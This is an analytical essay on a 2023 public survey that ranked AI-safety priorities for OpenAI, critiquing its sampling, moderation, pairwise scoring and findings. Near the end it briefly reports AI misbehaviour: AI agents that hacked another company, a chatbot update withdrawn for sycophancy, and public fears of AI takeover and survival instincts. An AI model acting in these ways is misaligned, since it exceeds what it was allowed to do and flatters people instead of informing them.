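# Participatory AI Risk Prioritization: the Collective Intelligence Project's 2023 alignment assembly with OpenAI

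## Who was asked, what they were asked, and why

In June 2023 the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,000 Americans what would make artificial intelligence safe for the public. Participants saw short statements two at a time, picked the one that mattered more to them, and could add their own statements for later participants to vote on. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), published that October, presents the resulting ranking, six recommendations, and a reply from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. AI companies mostly decided for themselves which risks to test their models for, as the news site Democracy Technologies noted in its account of the project, and no industry-wide standard specified them. CIP wanted the public to have some say in that choice.

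Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded CIP. Siddarth is a political economist who came from Microsoft's Office of the CTO and had worked on collective control of data. Huang had been a research engineer at the AI lab DeepMind and had published work on how people might choose principles for AI without knowing their own place in society. They use "collective intelligence" to mean the technologies, processes and institutions that help a group decide about shared concerns, including markets and corporations as well as elections.

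The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) calls a public consultation of this kind an alignment assembly. AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean that a system pursues the goals its makers intend, but CIP used it to mean that the technology fits the values of the people who live with it. *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, CIP's founding statement for the programme, says that this "requires connecting the public to power", and lists those with power as AI labs, the firms that supply labs with hardware and computing, investors, and policymakers. An alignment assembly therefore gathers people's views and then takes them to somebody who makes decisions. In this one, people voted online, and the only discussion among them was a six-person roundtable afterwards.

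*Alignment Assemblies*, from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), lists five pilots for 2023, including the one with OpenAI. In another, CIP asked participants in the White House's Summit for Democracy about generative AI and democracy. CIP also worked with Taiwan's digital ministry on government policy, and with Creative Commons on the use of openly licensed work in AI training. With Anthropic, it asked about a thousand Americans what principles a chatbot should follow, and Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the answers.

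OpenAI agreed only to be a "committed audience", which meant that it would attend the roundtable, consider the report and respond to it. It was not obliged to adopt any of the results. Elsewhere, CIP suggested that the results would have more influence. It told recruits that the process would inform decision-making at leading AI labs, and its programme page said the outcomes "will be used to inform model evaluations and release criteria". Perhaps "inform" is consistent with both descriptions, but a participant could reasonably have expected OpenAI to do more than respond.

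*How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024), which covers a separate OpenAI grant programme, reports an argument by Marci Harris of the organisation PopVox that a process that binds nobody is by definition not democratic and amounts to "market research". Her criticism seems about half right for the CIP pilot. OpenAI was free to ignore the public's wishes, as any buyer of market research is. But market research usually stays with the client, whereas CIP published the ranking and OpenAI had to answer it publicly.

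CIP also had some independence from the developers it worked with. According to Democracy Technologies, it took no money from them and kept editorial control. The report thanks One Project, a funder, for supporting the work. CIP's founders had reason to want that independence because, as TIME reported, they believe the tech industry's incentives can be bad for society at large. Still, OpenAI discussed the question before CIP asked it. Lama Ahmad, the OpenAI policy researcher on the project, recalled that she at first wondered whether it was the right question, but was persuaded partly because the answers would be "actionable and important for AI companies".

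### From evaluations to a question about safety

The question Ahmad had doubts about concerned evaluations, which are tests or studies that measure what an AI system does or how it affects people. An evaluation might measure how often a chatbot gets medical facts wrong, or how a year of heavy use affects someone's mood. This is an odd subject to ask a thousand members of the public about. In OpenAI's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), an online talk given that July, Siddarth explained that she and Huang had looked through the whole development of a model, from its training data to its terms of service, for the best place to start.

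In the report, CIP gave three reasons for choosing evaluations. First, an evaluation is specific enough to build, but choosing evaluations doesn't determine which concerns will rank highest. Second, if some people fear manipulation and others fear bias, researchers can write a test for each. Third, policymakers needed to know how large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT) behave, and there was little information about this.

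Siddarth had made much the same case in July. She said evaluation is "upstream" of other decisions because people can't sensibly choose principles for a system whose abilities they don't understand. When a listener worried that a search for shared values would push out minorities' values, she answered that evaluations are "additive" and that nobody has to reach consensus before using them.

Even if every concern can have its own test, Huang thought ranking was needed because evaluations existed for almost none of the things people might worry about, and somebody had to decide where to put the effort first. On this view, the ranking only sets the order in which tests are developed, and a statement near the bottom has to wait longer. Setting that order is a more modest task than deciding which risks are real, and a thousand non-specialists are much better placed to do it.

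*Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) reports that Siddarth accepted that one cannot walk up to people and ask what evaluations they would design. CIP instead asked people about their worries and mapped the expected answers to evaluations that researchers could build from them. Huang wanted experts to check that the list of risks was complete and that each one was feasible to study. She took a broad view of what counted as a study, which could even include a psychologist running a randomised trial on mental health. CIP's published account of how it wrote the statements does not mention such an expert check.

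CIP's internal guiding question was which LLM risks and harms the US public wanted to measure and mitigate, and how. Participants saw a simpler prompt, "When it comes to making AI safe for the public ...", and voted on ways to finish the sentence.

The plain version is easier to answer, but it is a different question because it covers AI in general rather than language models and leaves out measurement. People with no background in the field will think of laws, companies or their children well before they think of a test suite. The answers therefore show what people want somebody to guarantee, and CIP had to use its own judgement to work out which of those guarantees an evaluation could help with. The prompt also presupposes that AI is coming and that the task is to make it safe.

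### The thousand, and the ChatGPT users

CIP recruited its 1,000 participants over two weeks and matched them to the US population on age, gender, income and region. Half were women, 37.3% were from the South, and 16.8% had incomes under $25,000. CIP stated that these breakdowns match national census statistics, but 4.1% of participants were 75 or older, compared with roughly 9% of American adults.

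The bigger worry is that the table has no figures for education, race or ethnicity, religion, or political party. Huang said in the July talk that CIP had sought a representative sample by age, gender, income and ethnicity, but the report lists region instead of ethnicity. CIP may have balanced the sample on both and reported only one, or Huang may have misspoken. The report doesn't make clear which.

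A sample that matches the US population by region can still include too many or too few Republicans. That probably matters little for some statements, but many of them concerned regulation, on which American opinion tends to follow party.

A project from the same year shows that the fuller breakdown was feasible. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, asked the US public to help write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. They reported support for the results by race, education, religion and party as well as by age and gender. Readers sometimes confuse the two projects because both consulted Americans in 2023 and involved OpenAI. Konya's company, Remesh, led the guidelines project on its own platform with an OpenAI grant. CIP's vote ran on AllOurIdeas,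 a wiki-survey platform where respondents vote on statements and add new ones for others to vote on.

Matching the sample to the census also does not correct for differences in attitudes to AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) notes that some funded teams found online recruits more optimistic about AI than other people. CIP's invitation may also have favoured optimists. It described the organisers as researchers who wanted to build AI in line with the public's values, which gives people who don't want AI built at all less reason to accept.

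OpenAI wrote in its reply to the report that its participation included "sending the poll to a subset of ChatGPT users", who were not part of the sample. Huang had warned in July that if you talk only to users, "you might just find the most enthusiastic people in the room". But she also said that CIP had so far used "some mixture" of self-selected and representative input.

It is unclear whether the ChatGPT users' votes counted towards the published ranking. CIP described the participants as a representative 1,000 and did not say how many ChatGPT users responded, whether they voted on the same pool of statements, or whether they wrote any of the statements that participants added. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), a summary by Citizens Foundation, whose platform CIP used, also reports that OpenAI sent out the poll but does not explain what happened to the replies. If CIP kept the two groups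 apart, the ranking reflects only the matched sample, but if it pooled them, the ranking combines their votes in unknown proportions and the demographic table describes only some of the voters.

### Filling the pool

A wiki survey needs something for the first visitors to vote on, so the organisers write an opening set, known as seed statements. CIP wrote 92. It worked from three headings, each chosen because it could lead to an evaluation:

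- The nature of the risk or harm, whether technical, ethical, social or environmental.
- The radius of impact, meaning who uses the systems, who feels the effects, and how those effects differ between people.
- Measurement and mitigation: who should do it, how often, and whether the public should see the results.

CIP listed items of concern under each heading, then reworded each one in everyday language to complete the prompt. For instance, an item about systems appearing human became "The language model does not pretend to be human."

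Participants added another 44 statements that passed moderation, for a total of 136, so CIP had written about two thirds of the statements people could vote for. This is defensible, because CIP published the seed statements with their mapping to concerns, and a pool made only of public submissions would have started empty and probably stayed patchy. But it limits what the ranking can show, because a concern that neither CIP nor a participant wrote down could not be ranked, however many people shared it.

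CIP set its moderation rules in advance. Moderators removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense ("Kkk"), hateful or offensive, or irrelevant ("Want to learn more about this"). They also rewrote some statements whose grammar was confusing and put them back in the pool. CIP gave no before-and-after examples, so readers can't judge from the report how much the edits changed the meaning. The editing can't have been very heavy, since one statement that stayed in the pool asks for enough regulation "as to make this source is a positive for society".

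### The option nobody could vote for

One more rule removed statements that CIP "could not action on". Its example reads: "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL."

There is a decent case for the rule. CIP designed the exercise to produce a list that someone could work through, and OpenAI would not have shut down in response to a poll. Participants could also cast only so many votes, and a vote on a proposal that no one could act on doesn't help rank the others. Participants who wanted AI stopped could still support the strictest statements available.

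CIP did not apply the test evenly. The pool kept a statement that AI should "be regulated like nuclear weapons" and another that called for scrapping regulations and disclaimers to "just let it run wild". Participants could therefore vote for no restraint on AI, but not for refusing to build it. It is hard to see what OpenAI could do with the "run wild" statement that it couldn't do with the one about dabbling, since a lab can decline to build a model but can't repeal a law. CIP did find a study to go with the wish for fewer rules, as its appendix suggested regulatory impact studies to assess complaints about heavy-handed governance.

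Moats and Ganguly regard refusal of AI as the most important thing an open process can reveal. Participants "might see AI itself as a problem" and conclude that their communities do not need it. They also warn that taking part, even as a critic, can make the technology look inevitable. They had OpenAI's grant programme in mind, but the concern applies directly to this survey, whose organisers deleted the statement expressing such a refusal.

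A survey that did offer the option of a vote against development gives a rough idea of how many people would have chosen it. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) described two technologies to 295 Americans, one much like existing generative AI and one set five to ten years ahead, and asked whether each should exist. The existing kind was rejected by 13.9% and the future kind by 14.6%. Each person then picked the task they thought AI would change most drastically and considered what would follow from building an AI application for it and from not building one. Afterwards, 17% said that nobody should develop the application.

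These percentages don't apply directly to CIP's participants. Mun and colleagues recruited equal numbers from five ethnic groups and two age bands, so their sample was diverse but not representative of the country. They also asked a yes-or-no question, whereas CIP asked people to choose between two statements. The percentages still suggest a minority of roughly one in seven, which is too many people to treat as noise. Asking about refusal was also informative, because the harm people expected from *not* having an application predicted their final verdict better than the benefits or harms they expected from having it.

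A position with that much support might well have ranked low in CIP's results, which would have been useful to know. CIP could have kept the statement, ranked it with the others, and excused OpenAI from acting on it. CIP also didn't say how many statements this rule removed, so we don't have even a rough count of the people who tried to say no.

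## How pairwise votes became a ranking

Participants voted between pairs of the 136 statements left after moderation, using AllOurIdeas, a site that the sociologist Matthew Salganik's group at Princeton launched in 2010. *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012) explains the method. Salganik and Levy wanted to collect ideas that researchers hadn't thought of, as interviews can, while keeping the answers as easy to count as those from a questionnaire.

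CIP's participants used a pairwise wiki survey. After each choice, another pair appears, and anyone who is stuck can click "I can't decide". Respondents can stop after one vote or carry on for an hour.

Salganik and Levy wrote a "catch up" rule that favours pairs with fewer votes, because statements added late would finish with fewer votes than the seed statements if the site drew every pair with equal probability. The chance of seeing a pair is proportional to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of votes on that pair so far, so a pair with no votes is five times as likely to appear as a pair with four.

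The survey is also hard to rig because participants can't choose which pairs they see. CIP's 136 statements form 9,180 possible pairs, and each statement appears in only 1 in 68 of them, so a participant who wanted to promote a favourite would have to go through many other pairs first. In an earlier survey, somebody did this quickly by clicking "I can't decide" until the idea they wanted appeared. Salganik and Levy now discard any vote that directly follows a skip.

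The usual objection to asking people to rate each concern out of ten is that "one person's 7 is another person's 4", as the blogger kronosapiens (2026) puts it in *implementing active ranking*. People can also give every AI risk a 9, since nearly everyone worries about hate speech or false medical advice. A forced choice makes them put one concern ahead of another, which suited CIP's aim of setting priorities. But a single vote doesn't show how strongly the voter feels, so someone who cares a great deal about one statement and not at all about the other casts the same vote as someone who could barely choose between them.

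### What a score of 67 means

CIP calls its result the Priority Score and says that AllOurIdeas bases it on the "ratio of 'wins' to 'losses'". That is loose. The formula that Salganik and Levy give for the website is a percentage of wins with a small adjustment:

Score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

A hypothetical statement with 200 wins and 98 losses would score 100 × 201/300 = 67, the same as CIP's top statement. Its ratio of wins to losses would be about 2. The formula adds 1 to the wins and 2 to the total votes, which corresponds to assuming that every win rate is equally likely before any votes arrive. These additions give a new statement a score of 50 and keep the first few votes from moving it to 0 or 100. After a few hundred votes, they make almost no difference.

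A score of 67 means an estimated 67% chance that a randomly chosen participant would prefer the statement to another one chosen at random from this pool. It doesn't mean that 67% of people support the statement, since nearly everyone might support both it and the statements it lost to. The score also doesn't measure how severe the risk is.

A statement's score depends on which other statements it is compared with. If CIP had added 20 more statements that almost nobody liked, and the top statement had beaten them nine times out of ten, its score would have risen from 67 to 70 without anyone changing their mind. The score also doesn't show how divided participants were. A statement could score 50 because everyone finds it middling, or because half the participants always choose it and the other half never do.

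It is not certain that the 2023 survey used exactly this formula. An undated notice on the original Princeton site, above All Our Ideas' *About this project*, announces a move to Citizens Foundation within months. If CIP used the Princeton version, the formula was very likely the old one, because Ecosyste.ms' *allourideas / pairwise-api*, a code listing from about May 2024, shows no change to that site's code for more than two years. However, Citizens Foundation describes the survey as running on its own platform, and a speech published by PDIS, a digital office of the Taiwanese government, calls AllOurIdeas "an Icelandic tool", which both suggest that CIP used the newer version. The platform's current page, Citizens Foundation's *Wiki surveys*, gives no formula and states only that each score comes from all the votes cast.

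This probably matters little. CIP's published scores run from 20 to 67, so they look like win percentages. Ratios of wins to losses would run from about 0.25 to 2.

### Heavy voters and weak rivals

Salganik and Levy acknowledge two weaknesses of the simple score. It ignores who cast each vote, so a person who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of a person who votes once. It also ignores the strength of the opposing statement, so beating the least popular statement in the pool counts as much as beating the most popular.

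Unequal voting is the bigger worry here because CIP matched its participants to the census. This was an advance in principle, since Salganik and Levy had used volunteers in their own case studies and named representative sampling as an important next step. But the votes can still be unrepresentative if some groups vote more than others. In CIP's sample, 12.5% of participants were aged 18 to 24 and 18.6% were 65 or over. If the younger group had averaged 40 votes each, the older group 10 and everyone else 20, the younger group would have cast 24% of the votes and the older group 9%.

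Those averages are made up, but the number of votes each person casts on AllOurIdeas can vary widely. Salganik and Levy studied a survey on making New York City greener, run by the Mayor's Office, and one on education, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. If they had kept only the first ten responses from each person, and dropped anyone who gave fewer than ten, they would have lost about three quarters of the responses in each survey.

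CIP doesn't report how many votes each participant cast, or whether it set a minimum or maximum. If it asked every recruit to judge the same number of pairs, most of this problem goes away, unless the ChatGPT users OpenAI invited were in the same pool and kept voting longer.

Ignoring whether a statement's rivals were weak or strong probably did less damage. Chess rankings have the same problem, since a player can pile up wins against beginners. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2023) describes the usual statistical solution, which gives each player a strength and makes the probability of a win depend on the gap between the two players' strengths. In a wiki survey, though, the catch-up rule favours pairing each statement with rivals it hasn't yet been compared with. A statement with 300 comparisons would have been compared with each of its 135 rivals about twice,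 which limits how much it could have gained from weak rivals.

Salganik and Levy also built a statistical model that deals with both weaknesses. It is hierarchical, meaning that it estimates individuals' opinions and the average opinion together. Each respondent has a separate value for every statement, and the larger the gap between two values, the more likely that person is to pick the statement with the higher value. The model assumes that people's values for any one statement form a bell curve around a shared average. It relies mostly on a person's own votes if they voted a lot, and uses the average from other respondents to fill in values for statements the person never saw. A statement's score is the estimated chance that a respondent would choose it over a rival, averaged over all rivals and all respondents. Every respondent counts equally in that average, however often they voted.

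This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model fills in missing opinions using data that come disproportionately from people who vote a lot. Salganik and Levy give the example of a survey in which vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans vote more. The model would then overestimate how much non-vegans who never saw the idea of more bike racks would like it. They suggest adding respondents' characteristics to the model, which would have been a natural step with a census-matched sample.

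The website doesn't use this model because it shows scores live, and the full calculation took about 36 hours per survey on a fast desktop computer. In the New York and OECD surveys, the simple scores and the model's scores had a correlation of about 0.95. This suggests that the two methods produce a similar broad order, but they may still rank the top statements differently. CIP's published top and bottom scores are consistent with a standard deviation of roughly 7 points across the pool. With that spread and a correlation of 0.95, the two methods would typically differ by about 2 points per statement, while only 4 points separate CIP's first statement from its fifth.

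### How much of the order is noise

A statement that has won its only comparison scores 100 × 2/3, which also rounds to 67, so readers can't tell from a score alone how many votes it is based on.

Neither the CIP report nor Citizens Foundation's account of the project gives the total number of votes or any margins of error. The platform does count votes, and its published total since 2010 is more than 69 million. In other projects, Konya and colleagues reported nearly 100,000 votes from more than 1,500 participants, and Salganik and Levy showed a 95% interval for each of their top ten ideas.

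Each vote compares two of the 136 statements, so the number of votes needed is 68 times the number of comparisons per statement. The margins of error below are for a score of 67 at the 95% confidence level, assuming every vote is independent.

| Comparisons per statement | Total votes | Votes per participant | Margin on a score of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,800 | about 7 | ±9 |
| 400 | 27,200 | about 27 | ±5 |
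| 1,100 | 74,800 | about 75 | ±3 |

New Yorkers cast about 19 valid votes each, and the OECD's respondents cast about 15. If CIP's thousand participants had voted at those rates, they would have produced between 220 and 280 comparisons per statement, with a margin of error of about ±6 points.

CIP's top five statements scored 67, 66, 64, 64 and 63. Even with 400 comparisons per statement, the gap between first and fifth would have a margin of error of nearly ±7 points, so a repeat of the survey could easily produce a different order. Distinguishing a 4-point gap from chance would take around 1,100 comparisons per statement. The top statement's true score is also probably a little below 67, because finishing first out of 136 partly reflects luck.

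Votes from the same person aren't strictly independent, but this shouldn't widen the margins of error much unless a few people cast a large share of the votes. Someone who judged 27 pairs would have less than a 50% chance of seeing any particular statement.

The ranking can still separate popular statements from unpopular ones. The lowest statement scored 20. That is 47 points below the highest, a far larger gap than chance would produce even with only 100 comparisons per statement. But the top five, and probably many statements just below them, are best treated as roughly tied.

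### Why participants' own statements came first

Participants wrote all five of the top statements. Citizens Foundation takes this as a sign that the public expanded the experts' agenda instead of just validating it. The earlier surveys had similar results, with respondents writing 8 of New York's top 10 ideas and 7 of the OECD's, but the explanation can't be quite the same.

In New York, the Mayor's Office started with 25 ideas and approved 244 from respondents, who wrote 91% of the final pool. A random ordering would have put about nine of the respondents' ideas in the top ten. In the OECD survey, respondents wrote 81% of the pool, so a random ordering would have put about eight of their ideas there. The actual number was slightly lower in both surveys. Salganik and Levy found that respondents' ideas had a lower average score than the organisers' ideas. Respondents' ideas reached the top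 because there were so many of them and because their scores varied more, with some of the best and some of the worst ideas in the pool.

CIP's participants wrote 44 of the 136 statements, about a third, but their statements took all five top places. If authorship made no difference, this would happen about 0.3% of the time, so something about their statements other than how many there were probably explains the result.

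Participants' statements could sweep the top five largely because their scores varied more. If their scores had the same average as those of CIP's seed statements but varied twice as much, they would take all five places about half the time. Some of that variation could be noise, since a statement added on the last day might have had too few votes for its score to settle. The catch-up rule reduces this risk, but not enough for a statement added an hour before the survey closes.

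If spread were the only explanation, participants' statements should also be common at the bottom of the ranking. CIP listed the five lowest-ranked statements without naming who wrote them. The lowest two, which ask for AI to run wild and to speak freely, sound as if members of the public wrote them. Some of the other three sound more like CIP's own drafting. These are guesses based on style, and moderation would in any case have removed many of the worst submissions before anyone could vote on them.

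Wording may matter at least as much. Each of CIP's seed statements covered a single item, whereas participants could put several worries in one sentence or write something so broad that few people would vote against it. A sentence that names four dangers can win votes from people who care about any one of them. People may also prefer ordinary language. OECD staff liked the high-scoring "Teach to think, not to regurgitate" because their organisation would never have put it that way. New York's winning idea asked for a ban on fracking for gas in the area that supplies the city's drinking water, whereas the Mayor's Office would have written "protect the watershed".

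The explanation most favourable to public participation is that people raised concerns the organisers had missed. This happened in New York, where a respondent proposed plugging ships into the electricity grid so that they wouldn't run their engines in port. The idea involved both energy and freight, which different staff handled, and it wasn't among the office's own 25 ideas.

AllOurIdeas lets organisers download each vote, so CIP could have tested some of this. Each statement's wins, losses, author and entry date would show whether participants' statements scored higher on average or only varied more, and whether the winners had enough votes for their scores to be reliable. Separating the effect of wording from that of content would take a second, smaller survey. CIP could split the compound statements into their parts, rewrite some of its own seeds in a participant's style, and put them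 all to a new vote. If the rewritten seeds rose to the top and the split statements fell, participants had mostly found better wording for concerns already on CIP's list.

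## What participants ranked highest and lowest

CIP published the five highest-ranked and five lowest-ranked statements. The table shortens some of them. A statement's score is roughly the percentage of its comparisons that it won.

| Rank | "I want to make sure..." | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand how AI works; overreliance on something they don't understand is "a huge concern" | 67 |
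| 2 | There are "sufficient regulations" to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
| 3 | There are controls for fact checking, detecting hate speech and violence, and refusing harmful questions | 64 |
| 4 | "That it is used to help (not hurt) people" | 64 |
| 5 | Nobody uses AI for "subversive purposes", and its developers are transparent about what each module does | 63 |
| 132 | People don't become "overly attached" to chatbots, whether as friends or as romantic partners | 37 |
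| 133 | "The language model does just repeat" things that its user will agree with | 37 |
| 134 | "AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" | 35 |
| 135 | AI should be "free to speak as they wish just like people are" | 33 |
| 136 | "Get rid of regulations and disclaimers on just let it run wild" | 20 |

Most of the five highest-ranked statements are hard to vote against. Hardly anyone objects to AI that helps people instead of hurting them, and "sufficient" regulation is by definition the right amount. Most of the five lowest-ranked statements are drastic proposals or concern one narrow problem. CIP drew four findings from the vote, each based partly on statements so broad that almost everyone would agree with them.

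### How much regulation people wanted

CIP's first finding was that people want regulation and "categorically reject" a Wild West for AI. The main evidence is the 46-point gap between the statement in favor of sufficient regulations and the one in favor of letting AI run wild, which is far too large to be due to chance. Participants' written comments also support this finding. One visually impaired participant who relied heavily on AI still wanted companies to develop it "ethically and responsibly".

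"Categorically" is a slight overstatement, since the "run wild" statement won one comparison in five, although careless clicking probably explains some of those wins. CIP also reads too much into the free-speech statement's low score by treating it as a rejection of the Wild West. A voter could want strict rules for AI companies and still let chatbots discuss anything, and another might have disliked only the words "just like people".

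CIP doesn't mention the nuclear weapons statement under this finding, though the statement lost almost two thirds of its comparisons. Together with the other scores, that result suggests that participants wanted regulation but disliked both extremes. It's unclear how much regulation they wanted, because people who think existing law is sufficient and people who want a new federal agency could both vote for "sufficient regulations". The nuclear weapons statement also begins with the claim that AI models are dangerous, which may have put off some people who would accept strict controls.

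Ordinary polls can measure the share of people who want more regulation than they have, which this vote couldn't. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, of 1,320 US adults surveyed in June and July 2026, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that March, 74% said the government was not "doing enough to regulate the use of AI" and 13% said it was.

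Annenberg's middle option may explain part of the difference. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, but that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

Polls from 2026 make CIP's basic finding believable, though they can't confirm a vote from 2023. They also suggest that two gaps in what CIP reported about its participants matter little to this finding. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, so a sample that leaned towards one party would probably have changed the size of the result but not its direction. Among frequent AI users, 63% said so, compared with 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. If CIP counted the votes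 of the ChatGPT users whom OpenAI invited, they probably didn't change the finding much.

Support for drastic measures is harder to reconcile with the vote. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September 2026 that 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. Judging only by the nuclear weapons statement's score of 35, one might have expected far fewer to choose a halt.

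Opinion may have hardened. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) covers the same poll of 1,202 adults and describes growing fears after a series of security breaches, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But a low pairwise score can also hide a minority as large as 30%, because it doesn't measure how divided the voters were.

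### Governance against particular risks

After the vote, CIP sorted the statements into 15 categories of concern and labelled each one as a type of harm or a way of dealing with harm. The table lists the categories by average score, highest first.

| Place | Category | Statements | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oversight | 5 | Remedy |
| 2 | Understanding | 5 | Remedy |
| 3 | Governance | 32 | Remedy |
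| 4 | Misuse | 19 | Harm |
| 5 | Performance & Truthfulness | 12 | Harm |
| 6 | Advanced AI | 10 | Harm |
| 7 | Ecosystem (the structure of the AI industry) | 6 | Harm |
| 8 | Diversity & Inclusion | 14 | Harm |
| 9 | Social & Economic | 21 | Harm |
| 10 | Legality | 5 | Harm |
| 11 | Ethics & Behavior | 18 | Harm |
| 12 | Cognitive Impact | 3 | Harm |
| 13 | Wellbeing | 4 | Harm |
| 14 | Accessibility & Who's Impacted | 9 | Harm |
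| 15 | Non-Interference (objections to heavy-handed governance) | 3 | Remedy |

The category counts add up to 166, although the pool held 136 statements. CIP doesn't explain the extra 30 in its report, but it probably filed some statements under more than one category. The third-ranked statement, for example, would fit both Misuse and Performance & Truthfulness. If CIP put no statement in more than two categories, it counted 30 of them twice, and any popular statement among those 30 would have raised the averages of both its categories.

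The top three categories are all remedies, and CIP concluded from this that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. But a remedy can appeal to people who fear different things. Suppose a third of voters care most about scams, a third about lost jobs and a third about bias. Everyone's second choice is human oversight, and voters split evenly between the two harms that aren't their main worry. Oversight then beats each harm by two votes to one and scores 67, even though nobody put it first. Each harm loses to oversight, ties with the other two harms, and scores 44.

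People can give remedies and harms equal priority when they don't have to choose between them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and the same share want it to prioritise protecting US workers. CIP put its statements about jobs in the Social & Economic category, which ranked ninth.

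The order is also less certain because some categories are small. With a standard deviation of about 7 points across the pool, the average of five randomly chosen statements would typically land about 3 points from the overall average, compared with about 1 point for the average of 32. Small categories are therefore more likely to finish near the top or bottom by luck. The top two have five statements each and the bottom one has three, while every category with ten or more came between third and eleventh. CIP argues that Governance's third place is significant because the category is so large. This seems right, and its rank is better evidence of what participants prioritized than the rank of either category above it.

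Non-Interference probably ranked last in large part because of the "run wild" statement, which scored 20. If CIP filed the statement there, as seems likely, it lowered the average of three statements by 10 points compared with a score of 50.

Some of CIP's categories also combine very different worries. Ethics & Behavior, in eleventh place, covers privacy and child safety as well as toxic language, persuasion and chatbots that seem human. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 survey, 69% of people expected AI to be bad for personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, and 61% expected it to be bad for children's safety online. Those were the two worst results among the 13 areas it asked about. People may have had the same worries in 2023, but the category's average across 18 mixed statements wouldn't show them.

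### Overreliance and the roundtable

CIP's third finding is that people want to avoid overreliance on technology that "we do not understand". This comes from the winning statement, which says both that people should understand AI and that they shouldn't depend on it without understanding it, so a vote for it could mean support for either idea. CIP's executive summary broadens the wording to systems that "people, and researchers, do not fully understand", though the participant who wrote the statement mentioned only people. A company can help the public understand its product by explaining it better, but better explanations won't fill a gap in what researchers know.

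CIP's other evidence is the roundtable with OpenAI. Survey participants could say that they wanted to attend and why. CIP contacted the first few who replied, spoke to them for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious and available, and chose six. The six were therefore people who were interested enough in AI to volunteer and who replied early.

One woman who talked to ChatGPT every day compared it to GPS, which people now use instead of memorising routes. She feared AI could take away the ability to "really critically think independently" and saw herself "falling into that same trap". Another participant expected AI to become better than people at every decision, and worried people would lose control over their lives once governments relied on it. A third had thought he could teach a chatbot new traits by talking to it, but learned at the roundtable that conversations generally don't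 change a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

These accounts describe what overreliance is like for someone who uses the technology, which the score of 67 doesn't capture. CIP also drew on what participants said to define overreliance as people taking less part in decisions, accepting a chatbot's answers uncritically, and neglecting other sources of information. Much of the detail about what the term meant came from six people, although a thousand took part in the vote.

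Cognitive Impact, which covers effects on critical thinking, literacy and creativity, is the category closest to the roundtable's worries, and CIP suggests studying it with overreliance evaluations. It ranked twelfth, but it had only three statements, so its rank is uncertain and doesn't show that the public was indifferent to losing the ability to think critically. Understanding ranked second, so the vote still supports the first half of the winning statement better than the second. This reasoning is slightly circular, because CIP probably filed the winning statement under Understanding. If the other four statements there averaged 50, adding the winning statement's 67 would have raised the category's average by about 3 points.

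### Misuse, and the trouble with wording

Misuse ranked fourth, higher than any other category of harm, and Performance & Truthfulness, which covers AI working badly, ranked fifth. CIP says that participants worried more about others using AI for harmful purposes than about AI working badly. But CIP's definition of Misuse blurs this difference, because it includes accidents, such as a chatbot spreading a falsehood by mistake, as well as scams, hacking and weapons.

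CIP supports the finding with the statements ranked 3rd, 4th, 5th, 8th and 35th. The 3rd begins with controls for fact checking, but CIP left that part out when it quoted the statement to support this finding. The 4th, about helping and not hurting people, fits nearly any concern in the pool. Half of the 5th is about transparent development, which is a governance issue.

Participants gave two almost identical statements very different ranks. They ranked a statement that AI should not be "used to spread misinformation" 8th, and one that it should not be "used for disinformation" 35th. Misinformation is any false information, while disinformation is false information that somebody spreads deliberately, so if anything, the second should sound worse. Perhaps fewer people know the word "disinformation", or "spread" made the harm easier to picture.

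Chance could also explain much of the gap. If the scores follow a bell curve with the spread estimated above, the statement in 8th place would score about 61 and the one in 35th about 55. A gap that size is within the margin of error even with 400 comparisons for each statement. Either way, rank alone isn't a good measure of how much people care about a concern.

The September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll used a more direct question and gives CIP's finding better support. In that poll, 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CIP's participants put the two in the same order, ranking Misuse fourth and Advanced AI, the category for agents "taking over" or developing survival instincts, sixth. Sixth is quite high for a worry that people often associate with science fiction, and it placed Advanced AI ahead of bias,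 jobs and inequality. By 2026, nearly three quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

### Two statements that scored 37

A statement about people becoming too attached to chatbots ranked near the bottom, as did one about a model repeating what its user will agree with. The second seems to be missing a "not". As printed, voting for it means supporting a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear, so its low score would mean that participants disliked the idea. If participants saw the "not", or mentally supplied it, the low score means that they thought other problems were more urgent. It is unclear from CIP's report which version they saw.

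AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that none of the evaluations it used for release decisions had specifically tracked sycophancy. A lab that built its evaluations in the order of CIP's ranking would have built the one for sycophancy almost last.

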